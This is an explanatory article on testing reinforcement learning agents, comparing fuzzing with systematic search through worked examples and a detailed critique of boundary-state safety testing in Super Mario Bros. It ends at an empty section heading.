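# Combining fuzzing with systematic search to test reinforcement learning agents

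## Agents, violations and the two ways of testing

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, called the agent, acts in an environment, receives rewards and penalties, and gradually learns behaviour that earns more reward. Researchers have trained agents to play video games, steer simulated cars and keep robots upright. The trained agent is usually a neural network, so nobody can read its rules in the source code, and it may meet far more situations than anyone could try one by one. Testers therefore have to choose which situations to try, and two kinds of tool help them do this. Fuzzing generates many new tests by randomly changing earlier ones. Directed search picks each new test by estimating how close it comes to something the tester is looking for, such as an accident.

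### A small game

Frozen Lake is a small environment commonly used for practice in reinforcement learning. A walker has to cross a grid of ice squares from a start to a goal without falling into a hole. The *state* is the square the walker is on, and the *actions* are steps in the four directions. The ice is slippery, and in this example one step in ten carries the walker sideways. The reward is 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else.

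That is a *Markov decision process* (MDP), the standard model of such an environment. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (Tappler et al., 2022) writes it as (S, s₀, A, P, R). S is a finite set of states, s₀ the initial state and A the set of actions. P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s, a, s′) is the reward for that step. On the lake, P(first square, right, second square) = 0.9. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend on the present state but not on how the walker got there. The agent's *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state. Training looks for a policy with a high expected return, which is the sum of the rewards in a run, with later rewards discounted by a factor between 0 and 1.

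A run produces a *trace*, ⟨s₀, a₁, r₁, s₁, …, aₙ, rₙ, sₙ⟩, where each r is a reward. An *action trace* is the sequence of actions alone, such as "right, right, down". A tester can replay an action trace on the lake without the agent, but the walker may slip and end up on a different square. If each step has a one in ten chance of slipping, a ten-step action trace has no slips only about 35% of the time.

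A run ends when it reaches a goal state or an *unsafe state*, which here is a hole. Entering an unsafe state is a *violation*. Tappler and colleagues define two further sets of states and base most of their proposed safety testing on them. A state is *bad* if, under every policy, a run from it reaches an unsafe state with probability 1. Holes are trivially bad, but other states can be bad too. For example, if a strip of bare ice runs down one side of the lake, and anyone who steps onto it slides into a hole at the far end whatever they try, then every state on the strip is bad. A *boundary state* is a state that is not bad but has at least one action that leads to a bad state with nonzero probability, such as the square beside the strip. A tester can learn something about an agent by placing it beside the strip, where its choice still matters, but not by placing it on the strip, where no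 agent could avoid the hole.

A state is bad only if no policy has any chance of surviving from it. If the best possible play from some square still ends in a hole 99 times in 100, that square is not bad, and an agent that falls from it may have made no mistake. In a game without chance, a state that is not bad always has a safe way on, so an agent that fails from it has made a mistake.

### Fuzzing in ordinary software

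In 1990 Miller and colleagues fuzzed UNIX command-line utilities by feeding them random bytes, and about a third of the programs crashed or hung, according to the survey *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026). But purely random inputs don't get very deep into a program. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a program that does something special only if its input equals 42. If the input is a 32-bit integer, a random guess succeeds with probability 1/2³², or about once in 4.3 billion tries. The problem is worse for structured files. A stream of random bytes is almost never a valid MP3, so a music player rejects it before reaching the code where the interesting bugs are.

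Most fuzzers therefore start from *seeds*, inputs that are already well formed, and run a loop:

1. Pick a seed from the pool.
2. Mutate it: flip a few bits, add a small number to a few bytes, delete a block, or splice in a block from another seed.
3. Run the program on the result.
4. Let an *oracle*, the rule that separates faults from acceptable behaviour, judge the run.
5. Decide whether the new input should join the pool.

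The simplest oracle checks for a fatal signal from the operating system, such as a segmentation fault. It misses bugs that corrupt memory without stopping the program, so testers often compile in checks called sanitizers, which stop the program when it does something illegal.

The usual criterion for the last step is *coverage*. The tester instruments the program to record which branches of the code each run takes, and an input that reaches a new branch becomes a seed. Mutations of that seed may reach branches deeper in the code. *Program State Abstraction for Feedback-Driven Fuzz Testing using Likely Invariants* (2020) points to strong empirical evidence that this feedback increases the number of faults found in a given time.

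### What changes when the program is an agent

The analogy with software fuzzing largely holds. *Coverage-based Scene Fuzzing for Virtual Autonomous Driving Testing* (2021) applies it to driving simulators, where the values that configure a scene correspond to the input bytes, and a collision or a broken traffic rule corresponds to a program crash. But an agent responds to a sequence of states, each of which follows from the last, rather than taking one input and returning one output.

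One way to define a test is as a starting condition. Pang, Yuan and Wang (2021), in *MDPFuzz*, change only the initial state, because altering a frame mid-drive would break its continuity with the surrounding frames. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, also change nothing after the agent's first action. In Cart Pole, where the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, their test consists of four numbers, which are the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. For the driving simulator CARLA, Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use 66 numbers, including the route, the weather and the positions of other vehicles.

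The other way of testing uses an action prefix. Tappler and colleagues replay a trace of actions to bring the agent to a chosen state, then let the policy act for a fixed number of steps. The test fails if the run enters an unsafe state within those steps. The number of steps must be well above the length of the shortest path to the next unsafe state, or the run may end before a failure can occur. The advantage of a prefix is that the state it leads to is certainly reachable, whereas a mutated starting condition may describe a situation that no agent could solve. However, the agent under test might never enter that state on its own.

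Either way, one test is a whole run, because a single odd decision is poor evidence of a fault. Pang and colleagues put a driving agent through 1,000 runs of ten seconds, or 100 frames, each and forced the steering hard left or hard right in randomly chosen frames. No run ended in a collision when one frame in a hundred was overridden, and only 11.5% did when half were. The oracle should therefore report a fault only when a concrete bad outcome occurs. Running each test long enough to see one takes a lot of time when the simulator is slow. In twelve hours, the random-testing baseline of Kang and colleagues completed about 627,000 runs of Mountain Car, a toy problem in which a car rocks its way out of a valley, and about 2,400 runs of CARLA.

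Studies define bad outcomes differently. Falling over is a violation in the ordinary sense. In Mountain Car, however, Lin and colleagues fail the agent if the car has not reached the flag after 200 steps, even though this causes no harm. In CARLA, Kang and colleagues count late arrivals along with collisions. Fuzzing papers tend to call all of these "crashes". *Failure* is a better word for the whole group, and *violation* is best kept for entry into an unsafe state.

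The same test can also give different results from one run to the next. This happens with ordinary programs too, and *SoK* (2024), a study of how researchers evaluate fuzzers, lists the system clock, random-number calls and shared files among the causes. With agents, chance is often part of the task itself. Tappler and colleagues run every test several times and report the share of runs that fail. Lin and colleagues fix the random-number generator while a test runs, which makes the result repeatable but examines only one sequence of random events per starting condition. Sometimes neither method is enough. Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, knew of no way to control all the randomness in CARLA, where other vehicles choose their direction at junctions at random, so a test that failed once may pass on the next attempt.

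Finally, branch coverage provides little useful feedback when testing a policy network. A typical network performs the same sequence of additions and multiplications on every input, so the first test would cover nearly all the branches. Testers need another signal of novelty, such as the number of states that no earlier run had visited or an estimate of how unusual a sequence of states is. It is unclear whether such signals help as much as branch coverage does in ordinary software. When Mazouni and Gotlieb re-implemented MDPFuzz, its coverage guidance did not lead to more faults.

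### Directed search

A directed search needs a target and a way to tell whether a test came closer to it. Many directed searches use a genetic algorithm, which *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) describes as a loop over a population of test cases. In each round, the search recombines and mutates the current tests, runs the policy on each new test, gives it a fitness score, and uses the scores to select the next population. The loop ends when the budget runs out. On the lake, the fitness could be the smallest distance between the walker and a hole during the run.

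The search may target a violation, which is what most authors mean by search-based testing. It may also target a *solution*, a run that reaches the goal, which the search can find by playing the game without the agent. Tappler and colleagues find one with a depth-first search that backtracks whenever it meets an unsafe state. This run becomes their *reference trace*, and the places where the search backtracked show where the boundary states are along it.

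After an agent fails, a search can also look for a way to survive from the same starting state. If it finds one, the violation was avoidable and the agent is at fault. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this the bug confirmation problem. In a game without chance, a single surviving run proves that the violation was avoidable, but only an exhaustive search can prove that it was unavoidable.

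Fuzzing and directed search overlap. Like a directed search, a coverage-guided fuzzer uses a score to decide which inputs to keep, and Manès and colleagues describe a fuzzer, AFLGo, that sets its priorities to reach chosen locations in a program. Tappler and colleagues use a genetic algorithm to build *fuzz traces*, new action traces made by changing and recombining earlier ones. It is therefore useful to ask whether a tool's score rewards novelty, nearness to a target, or a weighted sum of the two.

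### Two aims that can part

A tester may want *wide coverage*, which means runs that pass through as many different states as possible, or *many violations*. A test must reach a state to find a fault there, but reaching it once may not reveal the fault. Suppose that an agent on the lake walks into the same hole every time it starts in one particular corner. A tester who restarts it there a thousand times will collect a thousand violations but see only a handful of squares. A second tester who starts the agent once on every open square will cover the whole lake. But if the agent falls into a hole in only one out of fifty runs from some square, a single run from that square has a 98% chance of missing the problem.

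Kang and colleagues measured something like this split. They gave each method twelve hours on BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot on rough ground, and averaged the results over five repetitions. A revised version of MDPFuzz found 11,945 failures, whose starting conditions fell into just 2 clusters. SeqDivFuzz, a fuzzer that cuts a run short when it resembles earlier ones, found 97 failures in 8 clusters, though the 8 is uncertain because the standard deviation across repetitions was about three quarters of the mean. Clustering the trajectories of the falls instead of the starting conditions reverses the ranking, with 13 clusters for MDPFuzz and 2 for SeqDivFuzz, so a claim that failures are diverse means little unless it specifies what varies. Both cluster counts measure variety among failures, not coverage of the state space, because they leave out runs that ended well.

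The number of failures reported also depends on the counting rule. Kang and colleagues treat two failures as distinct if either the starting condition or the trajectory differs, so a failure from a slightly different start counts as a new one. *Learning from the Test* (2026) reports both a total and a coarser count. For the coarser count, it divides the space of initial states into a grid, with five intervals per dimension in most environments, and counts the cells that contain at least one bug, so many failures from nearly the same initial state usually count as one.

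## What random perturbation and directed search each miss

In a simple example, a walker must cross four pits to reach the goal at the end of a corridor. It has two actions, run and jump, and the same actions always lead to the same place. The walker takes three actions at each pit, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible patterns. Only one pattern gets it across, and the right one differs from pit to pit. Reaching the goal takes 12 actions.

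If the tester picks every action at random, the walker passes a given pit with probability 1/8, so seven runs in eight end in the first pit. The walker reaches the fourth pit with probability (1/8)³, or 1 in 512, so random testing reveals little about what happens there. It passes all four with probability 1 in 4,096, and each additional pit multiplies the expected number of runs needed to pass them all by eight.

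A directed search saves the state at the edge of each pit, tries a pattern, and returns to that state if the walker falls. It needs at most 8 tries per pit, or 32 in all, and each additional pit adds at most 8 tries instead of multiplying the total. If the simulator cannot restore a saved state, the search must replay the run from the start before each try, and the worst case rises from 96 actions to 240. Random testing needs about 14,000 actions on average to get past all four pits once.

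Most of this gain comes from saving progress, not from searching systematically. A tester that saves the state at each pit but guesses patterns at random, forgetting which ones have failed, needs 8 guesses per pit on average, or 32 for the corridor. Working through the list without repeats takes an average of 4.5 per pit, or 18 in total. A fuzzer can also save progress if it keeps the run that got furthest as a seed and changes only the later actions. Purely random testing is the weakest form of fuzzing, so comparing the search only with it overstates the search's advantage over fuzzing.

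### A failure beside the solved path

Once the search has solved the corridor, the tester can perturb the solution by flipping one of its 12 actions at random. In a quarter of cases, the flipped action is one of the last three, so the walker still passes the first three pits and reaches the fourth. Random runs reach the fourth pit 128 times less often.

In this corridor, though, a tester learns nothing about an agent from the flipped runs. After one wrong action at a pit there is no way across, so handing over control at that point puts the agent in a bad state. Perturbation is useful when the environment allows some variation.

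Suppose we add a flat stretch three actions long, where no choice is fatal, before the third pit. A walker that runs the whole stretch reaches the pit fast, and one that jumps anywhere on it arrives slowly. The pit can be crossed at either speed, but the agent under test has learned to cross it only at full speed. The agent always runs on flat ground. The search happens to try "run" before "jump", so its solved run also arrives fast. Wherever the tester places the agent along that path, it reaches the third pit at full speed and passes.

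The solved run now has 15 actions, three of them on the flat stretch. Flipping any one of those three makes the walker reach the third pit slowly, so one in five perturbed runs exposes the problem if the tester replays the run to the edge of that pit and then lets the agent take over. A random run reaches the pit slowly only about once in 73 attempts.

A similar gap appears in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*. Tappler and colleagues searched Super Mario Bros. using only fast running and jumping to the right, which is enough to finish most levels, but some of the agents they tested could also run slowly. Their genetic algorithm then varied the solved run using each agent's own set of actions, but they used the results to compare rewards, not to look for violations.

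An agent that always runs will arrive slowly only if something else slows it down, such as a patch of mud or a delayed command. The tester has to decide whether this could happen where the agent will be used.

Random perturbation also has limits. If the agent failed only after two particular changes to the 15 actions, a random pair of flips would be the right pair once in 105 tries on average. If the corridor had a second route to the goal, a few flips would probably never find it. Search explores one route in depth, and perturbation tests variations around that route, but its coverage drops quickly with distance from the route.

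### What guidance costs

The number of failures a tool finds per hour is its hourly throughput multiplied by its hit rate. If random testing completes 1,000 tests an hour and 1% of them end in failure, it finds 10 failures an hour. A guided tool that completes 200 tests an hour needs a hit rate above 5% to find more. Guidance therefore finds more failures only if it raises the hit rate by a larger factor than it cuts throughput.

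The same analysis reduces throughput more in a fast simulator than in a slow one. If a test takes t seconds to run and the tool spends another a seconds on analysis, throughput falls by a factor of 1 + a/t. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025) reports that MDPFuzz spent just under a second per test on analysis for BipedalWalker and for one of two CARLA agents. The paper's own tool, CureFuzz, which favours unfamiliar sequences of states, spent about a hundredth of a second or less.

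In Kang and colleagues' experiments, random testing took about 0.07 seconds per run in Mountain Car and 18 seconds in CARLA. At those speeds, adding one second of analysis to each run would cut throughput about fifteenfold in Mountain Car and by about 5% in CARLA. CureFuzz completed a seventh as many tests as random testing in Mountain Car and 93% as many in CARLA. Its hit rate in CARLA was still no higher than random testing's. The slowdown in Mountain Car is much larger than an overhead of a hundredth of a second per test would explain, so a published overhead may not carry over to another machine or implementation.

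However, the product of throughput and hit rate measures how quickly a method finds failures, including repeats. Random testing finds distinct failures more slowly as it goes on, because more and more of its tests repeat what earlier ones have shown.

### When random testing is the better choice

Böhme and Paul (2015), in *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, worked out how much time this repetition wastes. They divide a program's possible inputs into k groups, where the inputs in each group either all reveal the same error or all work correctly, so testing one input is enough to check the whole group. A random tester draws inputs uniformly and may land in the same group many times. An idealised systematic tester draws each input from a group chosen at random among those it has not yet tested. A random test takes one unit of time and a systematic test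 takes c units, because finding a new group requires analysis. In the terms above, c is 1 + a/t.

After n units of time, the systematic tester has settled an average share of n/(ck) of the inputs, which grows linearly. If the groups are of equal size, the random tester has settled 1 − (1 − 1/k)ⁿ, which rises quickly and then flattens. With k = 100 groups and c = 2, the random tester has settled 55% of the inputs after 80 units, against 40% for the systematic one. The two are equal at 160 units, with about 80% settled, and the systematic tester leads from then on. The better method therefore depends on how long the tester plans to continue.

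Böhme and Paul show that random testing settles a share x of the inputs faster on average than systematic testing once c exceeds roughly 1/(ex(1 − x)), where e ≈ 2.718. This threshold is about 4.1 for 90% of the inputs and 37 for 99%. The bound is loose, and in their simulations of four distributions of group sizes, systematic testing was never faster on average at reaching 99% once c exceeded 7.

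If the goal is to find as many errors as possible in a fixed time, the sizes of the groups matter much more. The most skewed simulation had 1,000 groups, and most of them each covered less than a millionth of the input space. Twenty groups contained errors, and small groups were more likely to have them. After 10,000 tests, the random tester had found fewer than 3 of the 20 errors on average. The systematic tester could take up to 100 times as long per test and still do at least as well.

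The original corridor is skewed in the same way. Its 4,096 action sequences can be grouped by where the run ends, since the analysis isn't limited to grouping by error. Of these sequences, 87.5% end in the first pit and 10.9% in the second, so a tester can settle more than 98% of the inputs without ever reaching the third. For tasks made of successive obstacles, the share of inputs settled is a poor guide to how much the tester has learned.

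Böhme and Paul also propose a hybrid that tests at random until finding the next new group is expected to take more than c units, then switches to systematic testing. With groups of equal size and c = 2, it switches once half the groups are settled. They prove that the hybrid needs no more time on average than either method alone to reach any given number of groups, provided c is known and constant and switching takes no time. In their simulations, the hybrid matched or beat the better of the two methods, except in the most skewed case, where it lagged slightly for a while.

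### Which assumptions fail for agents

In the model, an input that fails once will always fail, which is often untrue of agents. A tester needs 149 runs from the same starting state to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in one run out of fifty. Visiting each group once is not enough to find such failures reliably, so some of the random tester's repeats become useful.

The model also assumes that the systematic tester groups inputs perfectly, which no real tool does. Böhme and Paul acknowledge this and conclude that real systematic tools probably have to do less analysis than the model's limits allow. Grouping is likely to be even harder for agents, because two starting positions a centimetre apart may lead to different outcomes, and there is no readable source code to show where the boundary is.

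Fuzzers build new tests from old ones, which breaks a different assumption, that random tests are independent and uniform. In the corridor, perturbing a solved run gives a 128-fold gain. The analysis therefore bounds the advantage of guidance over blind sampling, but it is little help in comparing guidance with a fuzzer that has a good seed.

The time per test also varies. A run lasts three actions if the agent falls into the first pit and twelve if it reaches the goal, so tests become slower as the tester gets better at reaching the far end.

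When the simulator is slow, analysis adds relatively little to the time each test takes, so c is close to 1 and the argument that guidance takes too long loses most of its force. But a slow simulator also limits the number of tests, and with few tests there are few repeats to avoid. If 2,400 random tests (about what Kang and colleagues managed in twelve hours of CARLA) were spread over a million groups of equal size, they would land in about 2,397 different groups. A systematic tester that never repeated a group would reach only three more. In such a simulator, then, guidance is worthwhile only if it reaches small groups that random tests would miss, and tasks with successive obstacles probably have many of them. The hybrid's switching rule is also harder to apply there, because it extrapolates from past discoveries and a short record gives a poor estimate.

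### The precedent in ordinary software

Software testers already combine the two approaches in *hybrid fuzzing*. The directed part is *symbolic execution*, which treats the input as an unknown, collects the conditions it must meet to follow a certain path through the program, and uses a constraint solver to compute a value that meets them. Stephens, Grosen and colleagues (2016) illustrated their tool *Driller* with a toy program that accepts a number only if it is greater than 10 and its square equals 152,399,025. Random guessing is very unlikely to find that number, but a solver can compute that it is 12,345. If the program instead accepts any number between 10 and 100, a few guesses will find one without a solver.

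Symbolic execution alone is not enough, because the number of paths explodes as a program grows. It is also slow, which *SAVIOR* (2019) attributes to the emulation or heavy instrumentation it requires. In *Improving Function Coverage with Munch*, Ognawala, Hutzelmann and colleagues (2017) write that fuzzing generally fails to produce inputs varied enough to exercise every path, and that symbolic execution may not cover many paths either.

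The simplest remedy, described in *An Exploratory Survey of Hybrid Testing Techniques Involving Symbolic Execution and Fuzzing* (2017), is to fuzz briefly and then aim symbolic execution at the branches that fuzzing did not take. According to *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing*, Driller runs symbolic execution only when the fuzzer has found no new coverage for a set period, and only on the seed that is stuck. This is close to Böhme and Paul's rule, but uses a fixed waiting time instead of a forecast.

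*Driller* found as many vulnerabilities as the top-scoring team in the same time on 126 programs from the qualifying event of the DARPA Cyber Grand Challenge, a US government competition in automated security. This comparison does not show how much symbolic execution added to the fuzzing.

Testers of agents can divide the work between fuzzing and systematic search more easily than they can use a solver. A solver needs explicit conditions such as x² = 152,399,025, and these are hard to extract from a policy network or a physics simulator in a form the solver can handle. In the corridor, the search uses the saved state instead of a solver. It can return to the edge of the pit and try another pattern without determining why the last one failed.

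## Depth-first search for a solution and for states next to danger

In the corridor, a search that saved its progress got past four pits in a few dozen tries. Each failed try also revealed a spot where a wrong action is fatal. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* builds its safety tests from such spots. A depth-first search solves the game without the agent, and the tester then starts the agent at the points where the search backtracked. Competitions in Super Mario Bros. and the dungeon game NetHack partly motivated this approach. The best entrants were programs that reason with explicit symbols, and they found solutions faster than neural networks did.

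### How the search works

Depth-first search follows one line of play until it fails, returns to the last state with something left to try, and continues from there. It keeps a list of every state it has visited and a set, *Explored*, of the states it has given up on. From the current state, it proceeds as follows:

1. Perform the next untried action and observe the state it leads to.
2. If that state is already on the visited list, ignore it and go back to step 1. Otherwise, add it to the list and move there.
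3. If the new state is a goal, stop the whole search.
4. If the new state is unsafe, add it to Explored and return to the previous state.
5. If it is neither, start again at step 1 from the new state.

When a state has no untried actions left, the search also adds it to Explored and returns to the state before it. After the search stops, the reference trace consists of the visited states that are not in Explored, in order. A state on the trace is a boundary state if one of its successors is in Explored.

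The paper gives an example with two actions, a and b, in which the search takes ten steps from the initial state s₀:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | a | a | b | a | b | b | a | a | b | b |
| State entered | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ | s₅ | s₆ | s₇ | s₈ | s₉ | s₁₀ |
| In Explored at the end | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no |

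From s₁, action a leads to s₂. Every path the search tries from there fails, so s₂, s₃, s₄ and s₅ end up in Explored. Back at s₁, action b leads to s₆, and from there action a leads to s₇. The search abandons two more states, s₈ and s₉, before action b takes it from s₇ to the goal, s₁₀. Removing the six abandoned states leaves a four-action solution from s₀ through s₁, s₆ and s₇ to s₁₀. The boundary states are s₁ and s₇, because from each of them the search first went to a state it later abandoned.

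The search accepts the first run that reaches the goal as its solution, even if that run takes a long detour.

### How many times to repeat an action

On slippery ice, the same action can lead to different squares, so the search performs each action several times before moving on to the next. This practice comes from *Learning Nondeterministic Mealy Machines* (Khalili and Tacchella, 2014), a paper on inferring models of systems that can respond differently to the same input.

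To see how many repetitions are enough, take an outcome with probability p. The chance that n independent tries all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants to see the outcome at least once with confidence c needs this chance to be no more than 1 − c. Taking logarithms and dividing by log(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ log(1 − c) / log(1 − p).

For c = 0.9 and p = 0.1, the right-hand side is 21.9, so the search needs 22 repetitions. Tappler and colleagues set p to the smallest nonzero transition probability in the environment, so every other possible outcome is at least as likely.

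This derivation is correct for one outcome of one action. The paper, however, claims that the same number of repetitions ensures "observing all possible states with a probability of at least c", which is false even for a single action with two rare outcomes. If the walker slips left one time in ten and right one time in ten, both slips occur within 22 tries only 81% of the time. With 100 independent outcomes of probability 0.1, each from a different action, the chance of seeing them all is 0.9015¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%. On average the search would miss about ten of them.

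The error is easy to fix by repeating each action more often. The search needs 66 repetitions per action instead of 22 to see all 100 outcomes with 90% confidence, and 109 are enough for 10,000 outcomes. A bigger difficulty is that the tester has to know p, which they can't look up in a simulator they can only run. If the rarest slip has probability 0.01 and the tester assumes 0.1, 22 tries will catch it only about 20% of the time. Catching it with 90% confidence would take 230 tries.

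### When the search mislabels a state

The paper treats the states that the search flags as a subset of the true boundary states. A true boundary state has an action that may lead to a bad state, but a state's presence in Explored only means that the search found no new way forward from it, which can happen even if the state is not bad.

One reason is an unlucky sample. Suppose a ledge has only two exits, a drop and a bridge that the walker crosses one time in ten. The ledge is not bad, because a run can survive it. But in about one search in ten, all 22 tries at the bridge end in a fall, so the search backtracks from the ledge and flags the state before it. This mistake does little harm because most testers would want to test an agent near such a ledge anyway.

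The check for loops causes a more awkward mistake. Suppose a lake has no holes but has a dead-end nook beside the path. When the search steps into the nook, the only exit leads back to the path, which is already on the visited list. The search therefore ignores the exit, backtracks and flags the path square as a boundary state, although the walker could have turned round. Any agent will pass a safety test there, so such false boundary states make the agent look safer than it is. The problem matters less in Super Mario Bros. if the search moves only to the right, because it then cannot return to an earlier position.

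Missed boundary states are more serious, because they leave dangerous places untested. In the ten-step example, action a worked at s₆, so the search never tried b. If b leads off a cliff, s₆ is a boundary state that the search did not flag. In the corridor, all 12 choices are fatal if wrong, but a search that tries "run" before "jump" flags only the ones where the right action is "jump". If the pattern for some pit is run, run, run, the search crosses it without turning back and flags no boundary state there. Trying the actions in the opposite order would produce a different set of boundary states.

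The search also misses some boundary states by chance, and more repetitions don't help. Suppose that moving forward from a square on the path drops the walker into a hole one time in ten. The first sample is then a normal step nine times in ten. If that step leads to the goal, the search stops without making the other 21 tries. The search completes its repetitions only for actions that have not led to the goal, so the confidence level does not apply to the actions in the reference trace.

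A tester could find many of the missed states by trying every action at every state in the finished trace. But deciding whether each new successor is bad might take another search.

### Three sets of safety tests

The boundary states provide the tester with places to start the agent. Tappler and colleagues build three test suites from them.

The *simple boundary suite* has one test per boundary state. The tester replays the reference trace up to that state and hands control to the agent.

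The *interval suite* adds tests that start a few steps before and after each boundary state on the reference trace. With an interval size of 2, each boundary state produces up to five tests. The idea comes from ordinary software testing, where a tester who suspects a problem at a limit of 100 also tries 99 and 101. Starting earlier lets the agent choose how to approach the danger, while starting later may place it in the middle of a manoeuvre that the reference trace began, such as a jump.

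The *action-coverage suite* starts k steps before each boundary state and plays every sequence of k actions before the agent takes over. If A is the set of actions, that makes |A|ᵏ tests per boundary state. With five actions, a level with 30 boundary states needs 750 tests for k = 2 and 3,750 for k = 3, compared with 30 for the simple suite.

In all three suites, a test fails if the agent enters an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps after taking over, and passes otherwise. A test is invalid if the replay consistently ends the game before the agent gets control.

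The simple and interval suites have an important advantage. They start the agent only in states on the reference trace, and the rest of the trace is a known way to the goal. If the agent fails there, nobody can object that the situation was hopeless. (On slippery ground the objection has some force, because the reference run may have been lucky and the replay may end up somewhere else.)

The action-coverage suite lacks this advantage. At a pit in the corridor, one wrong action is fatal, so half of the one-action variations start the agent in a position from which it can't recover. The validity rule removes these tests only if the walker has already hit the bottom of the pit. A high fail rate on this suite may therefore reflect the environment as much as the agent, and a tester would have to check whether the agent could have survived from each failing start before attributing the failure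 to the policy.

### The Super Mario Bros. experiment

The 2022 experiment used agents from a tutorial for PyTorch, a machine-learning library. Each agent received the last four frames of the game as small grey images, which let it detect motion. The agents used deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the expected return from each available action. They earned up to 5 points per step for moving right, lost points as time passed, and lost 25 points for dying.

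*Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* compares agents with three different action sets. The 2-moves agent could only run fast and jump to the right. The basic agent could also run slowly in either direction. The right-complex agent had the largest action set. It could run slowly to the right but not to the left, and could press up and down. Training each agent for 80,000 episodes took several days on a computing cluster, while the search for the reference trace took a few minutes on a laptop. Each safety test ran 10 times, and the agent played for 40 steps each time.

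Every suite found violations in every agent. On the simple suite, the right-complex agent failed in about 38% of cases and the 2-moves agent in 10%. The right-complex agent failed least often at the early boundary states, which it had encountered most often in training.

The gap between 38% and 10% is large, but its cause is less clear. Tappler and colleagues suggest that a small action set makes training easier. But the search also used only the 2-moves agent's two actions, so the reference trace moves through the level the way that agent does, and the right-complex agent may have started more of its tests in situations it seldom reached by itself. The experiment also appears to include only one trained agent per action set, and agents trained in the same way can behave differently.

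The interval suite found violations at the third and fourth boundary states that the simple suite had missed, so an agent can pass from the point where the search turned back and still fail from a few steps away. Part of this gain may come from running more tests, since an agent that fails one time in ten from a given state will still pass all ten runs of a test 35% of the time. In an appendix example with a different agent, the simple suite recorded failures at the eleventh boundary state, while a larger suite that included the same test recorded none.

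Agents trained on the game's second level did considerably worse. That level has more boundary states, and the 2-moves agent, still the safest of the three, failed nearly every time at several of them. These are the most convincing failures in the experiment, because the reference trace shows that Mario could have survived, and ten runs are enough to detect a failure that almost always happens. Action coverage with k = 2 was so slow on this level that the suite for the right-complex agent did not finish before the paper's submission deadline.

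The reward an agent earned was only a rough guide to its safety. Agents with higher average rewards usually failed less often, with a correlation of −0.7 between reward and fail rate across all agents, stages of training and suites on the first level. But after only 20,000 episodes of training, the basic agent was the safest and also earned the least. This may be because an agent passes a test if it is alive after 40 steps, even if it has only stood still or backed away from a pit.

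Tappler and colleagues also tried to make the agents more careful by rewarding progress less often, which made the 25-point penalty for dying relatively larger. After 20,000 episodes, these agents were less safe than those trained on the original rewards in every comparison but one. The right-complex agent learned to survive the twelfth boundary state, where its counterpart had failed, but it did worse at most of the others. A single overall fail rate would not have shown both differences.

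### Does the method need a stochastic policy?

In *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022) present a rival tool, STARLA, which searches for failing runs of the agent itself. They argue that boundary testing applies only to agents with a stochastic policy, which chooses among actions at random. If so, boundary testing would be of little use in safety-critical systems, where designers usually want the same situation to produce the same action.

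The procedure works whether or not the policy involves chance, because the tester replays some actions and then lets the policy continue. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* defines a policy as a function that assigns one action to each state. The tested deep Q-learning agents normally take the action with the highest estimated return, which is a deterministic rule except when two estimates are equal. Tappler and colleagues mention only such ties as a source of randomness in the trained agent.

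During training, the PyTorch agent sometimes explores by picking a random action, and in these experiments the probability of doing so never fell below 0.1. The paper does not state whether the agent still did this during the tests. If it did, more than 98% of the 40-step tests would have included at least one random action, and the fail rates would exaggerate how unsafe the learned policies were. This would affect how to interpret the 38% and the 10%, but it would not restrict the method to stochastic policies.

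The objection is better understood as a disagreement about what counts as a fault. Zolfagharian and colleagues accept a failing run as evidence only if the agent would have chosen every action in it. A deterministic agent could never have produced the opening actions of a boundary test if it would have taken any of them differently, though a stochastic agent that gives every action some chance could have. Tappler and colleagues assume instead that a safe agent should avoid violations in any situation.

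The better standard depends on whether anything could push the agent off its usual path in use, as with the corridor agent that always runs. A boundary test doesn't measure how likely the agent is to reach the state where it fails, so the 38% is not an estimate of how often Mario dies in normal play.

### Tasks that search cannot solve

The method produces nothing until the search has completed the task. Zolfagharian and colleagues point out that a suitable reference trace may be hard to find, and that repeating every action takes a lot of computation when there are many actions.

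The search was fast in the published experiments. Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues (2024), in *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data*, reused the method on the first four levels of Super Mario Bros., where the search took between 8 and 153 seconds per level. It took less than a fifth of a second in four gridworlds, where the agent walks between rooms, opens doors and avoids lava. But these searches had only a few actions to choose from. The Mario actions were running and jumping to the right, and in the gridworlds the experimenters kept only the actions needed to reach the goal.

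Depth-first search works well when a mistake has immediate consequences, as it does at a pit, but it can be very slow when the consequences come much later. If a wrong choice makes failure certain 20 steps later, and the states along the way never repeat, a search with two actions may have to try 2²⁰ sequences (about a million) before it revises that choice. With five actions, the number is about 95 trillion. In a small grid, the visited list prevents this because different sequences keep leading back to the same squares. In a driving simulator, almost no two states are identical, so the list hardly helps unless the tester treats similar states as one. The search may then ignore a safe state because it resembles one that failed.

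The algorithm also assumes a finite set of actions and a goal at which to stop. For a steering wheel, the tester has to choose a few angles to try. For a task like balancing a pole, the tester has to decide how long the pole must stay up for the task to count as solved. If the search fails, a recording of a human player could serve as the reference trace, but a recording of a successful run contains no failed branches, so the tester would still have to look for boundary states by trying other actions along it.

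### The need to return to a state

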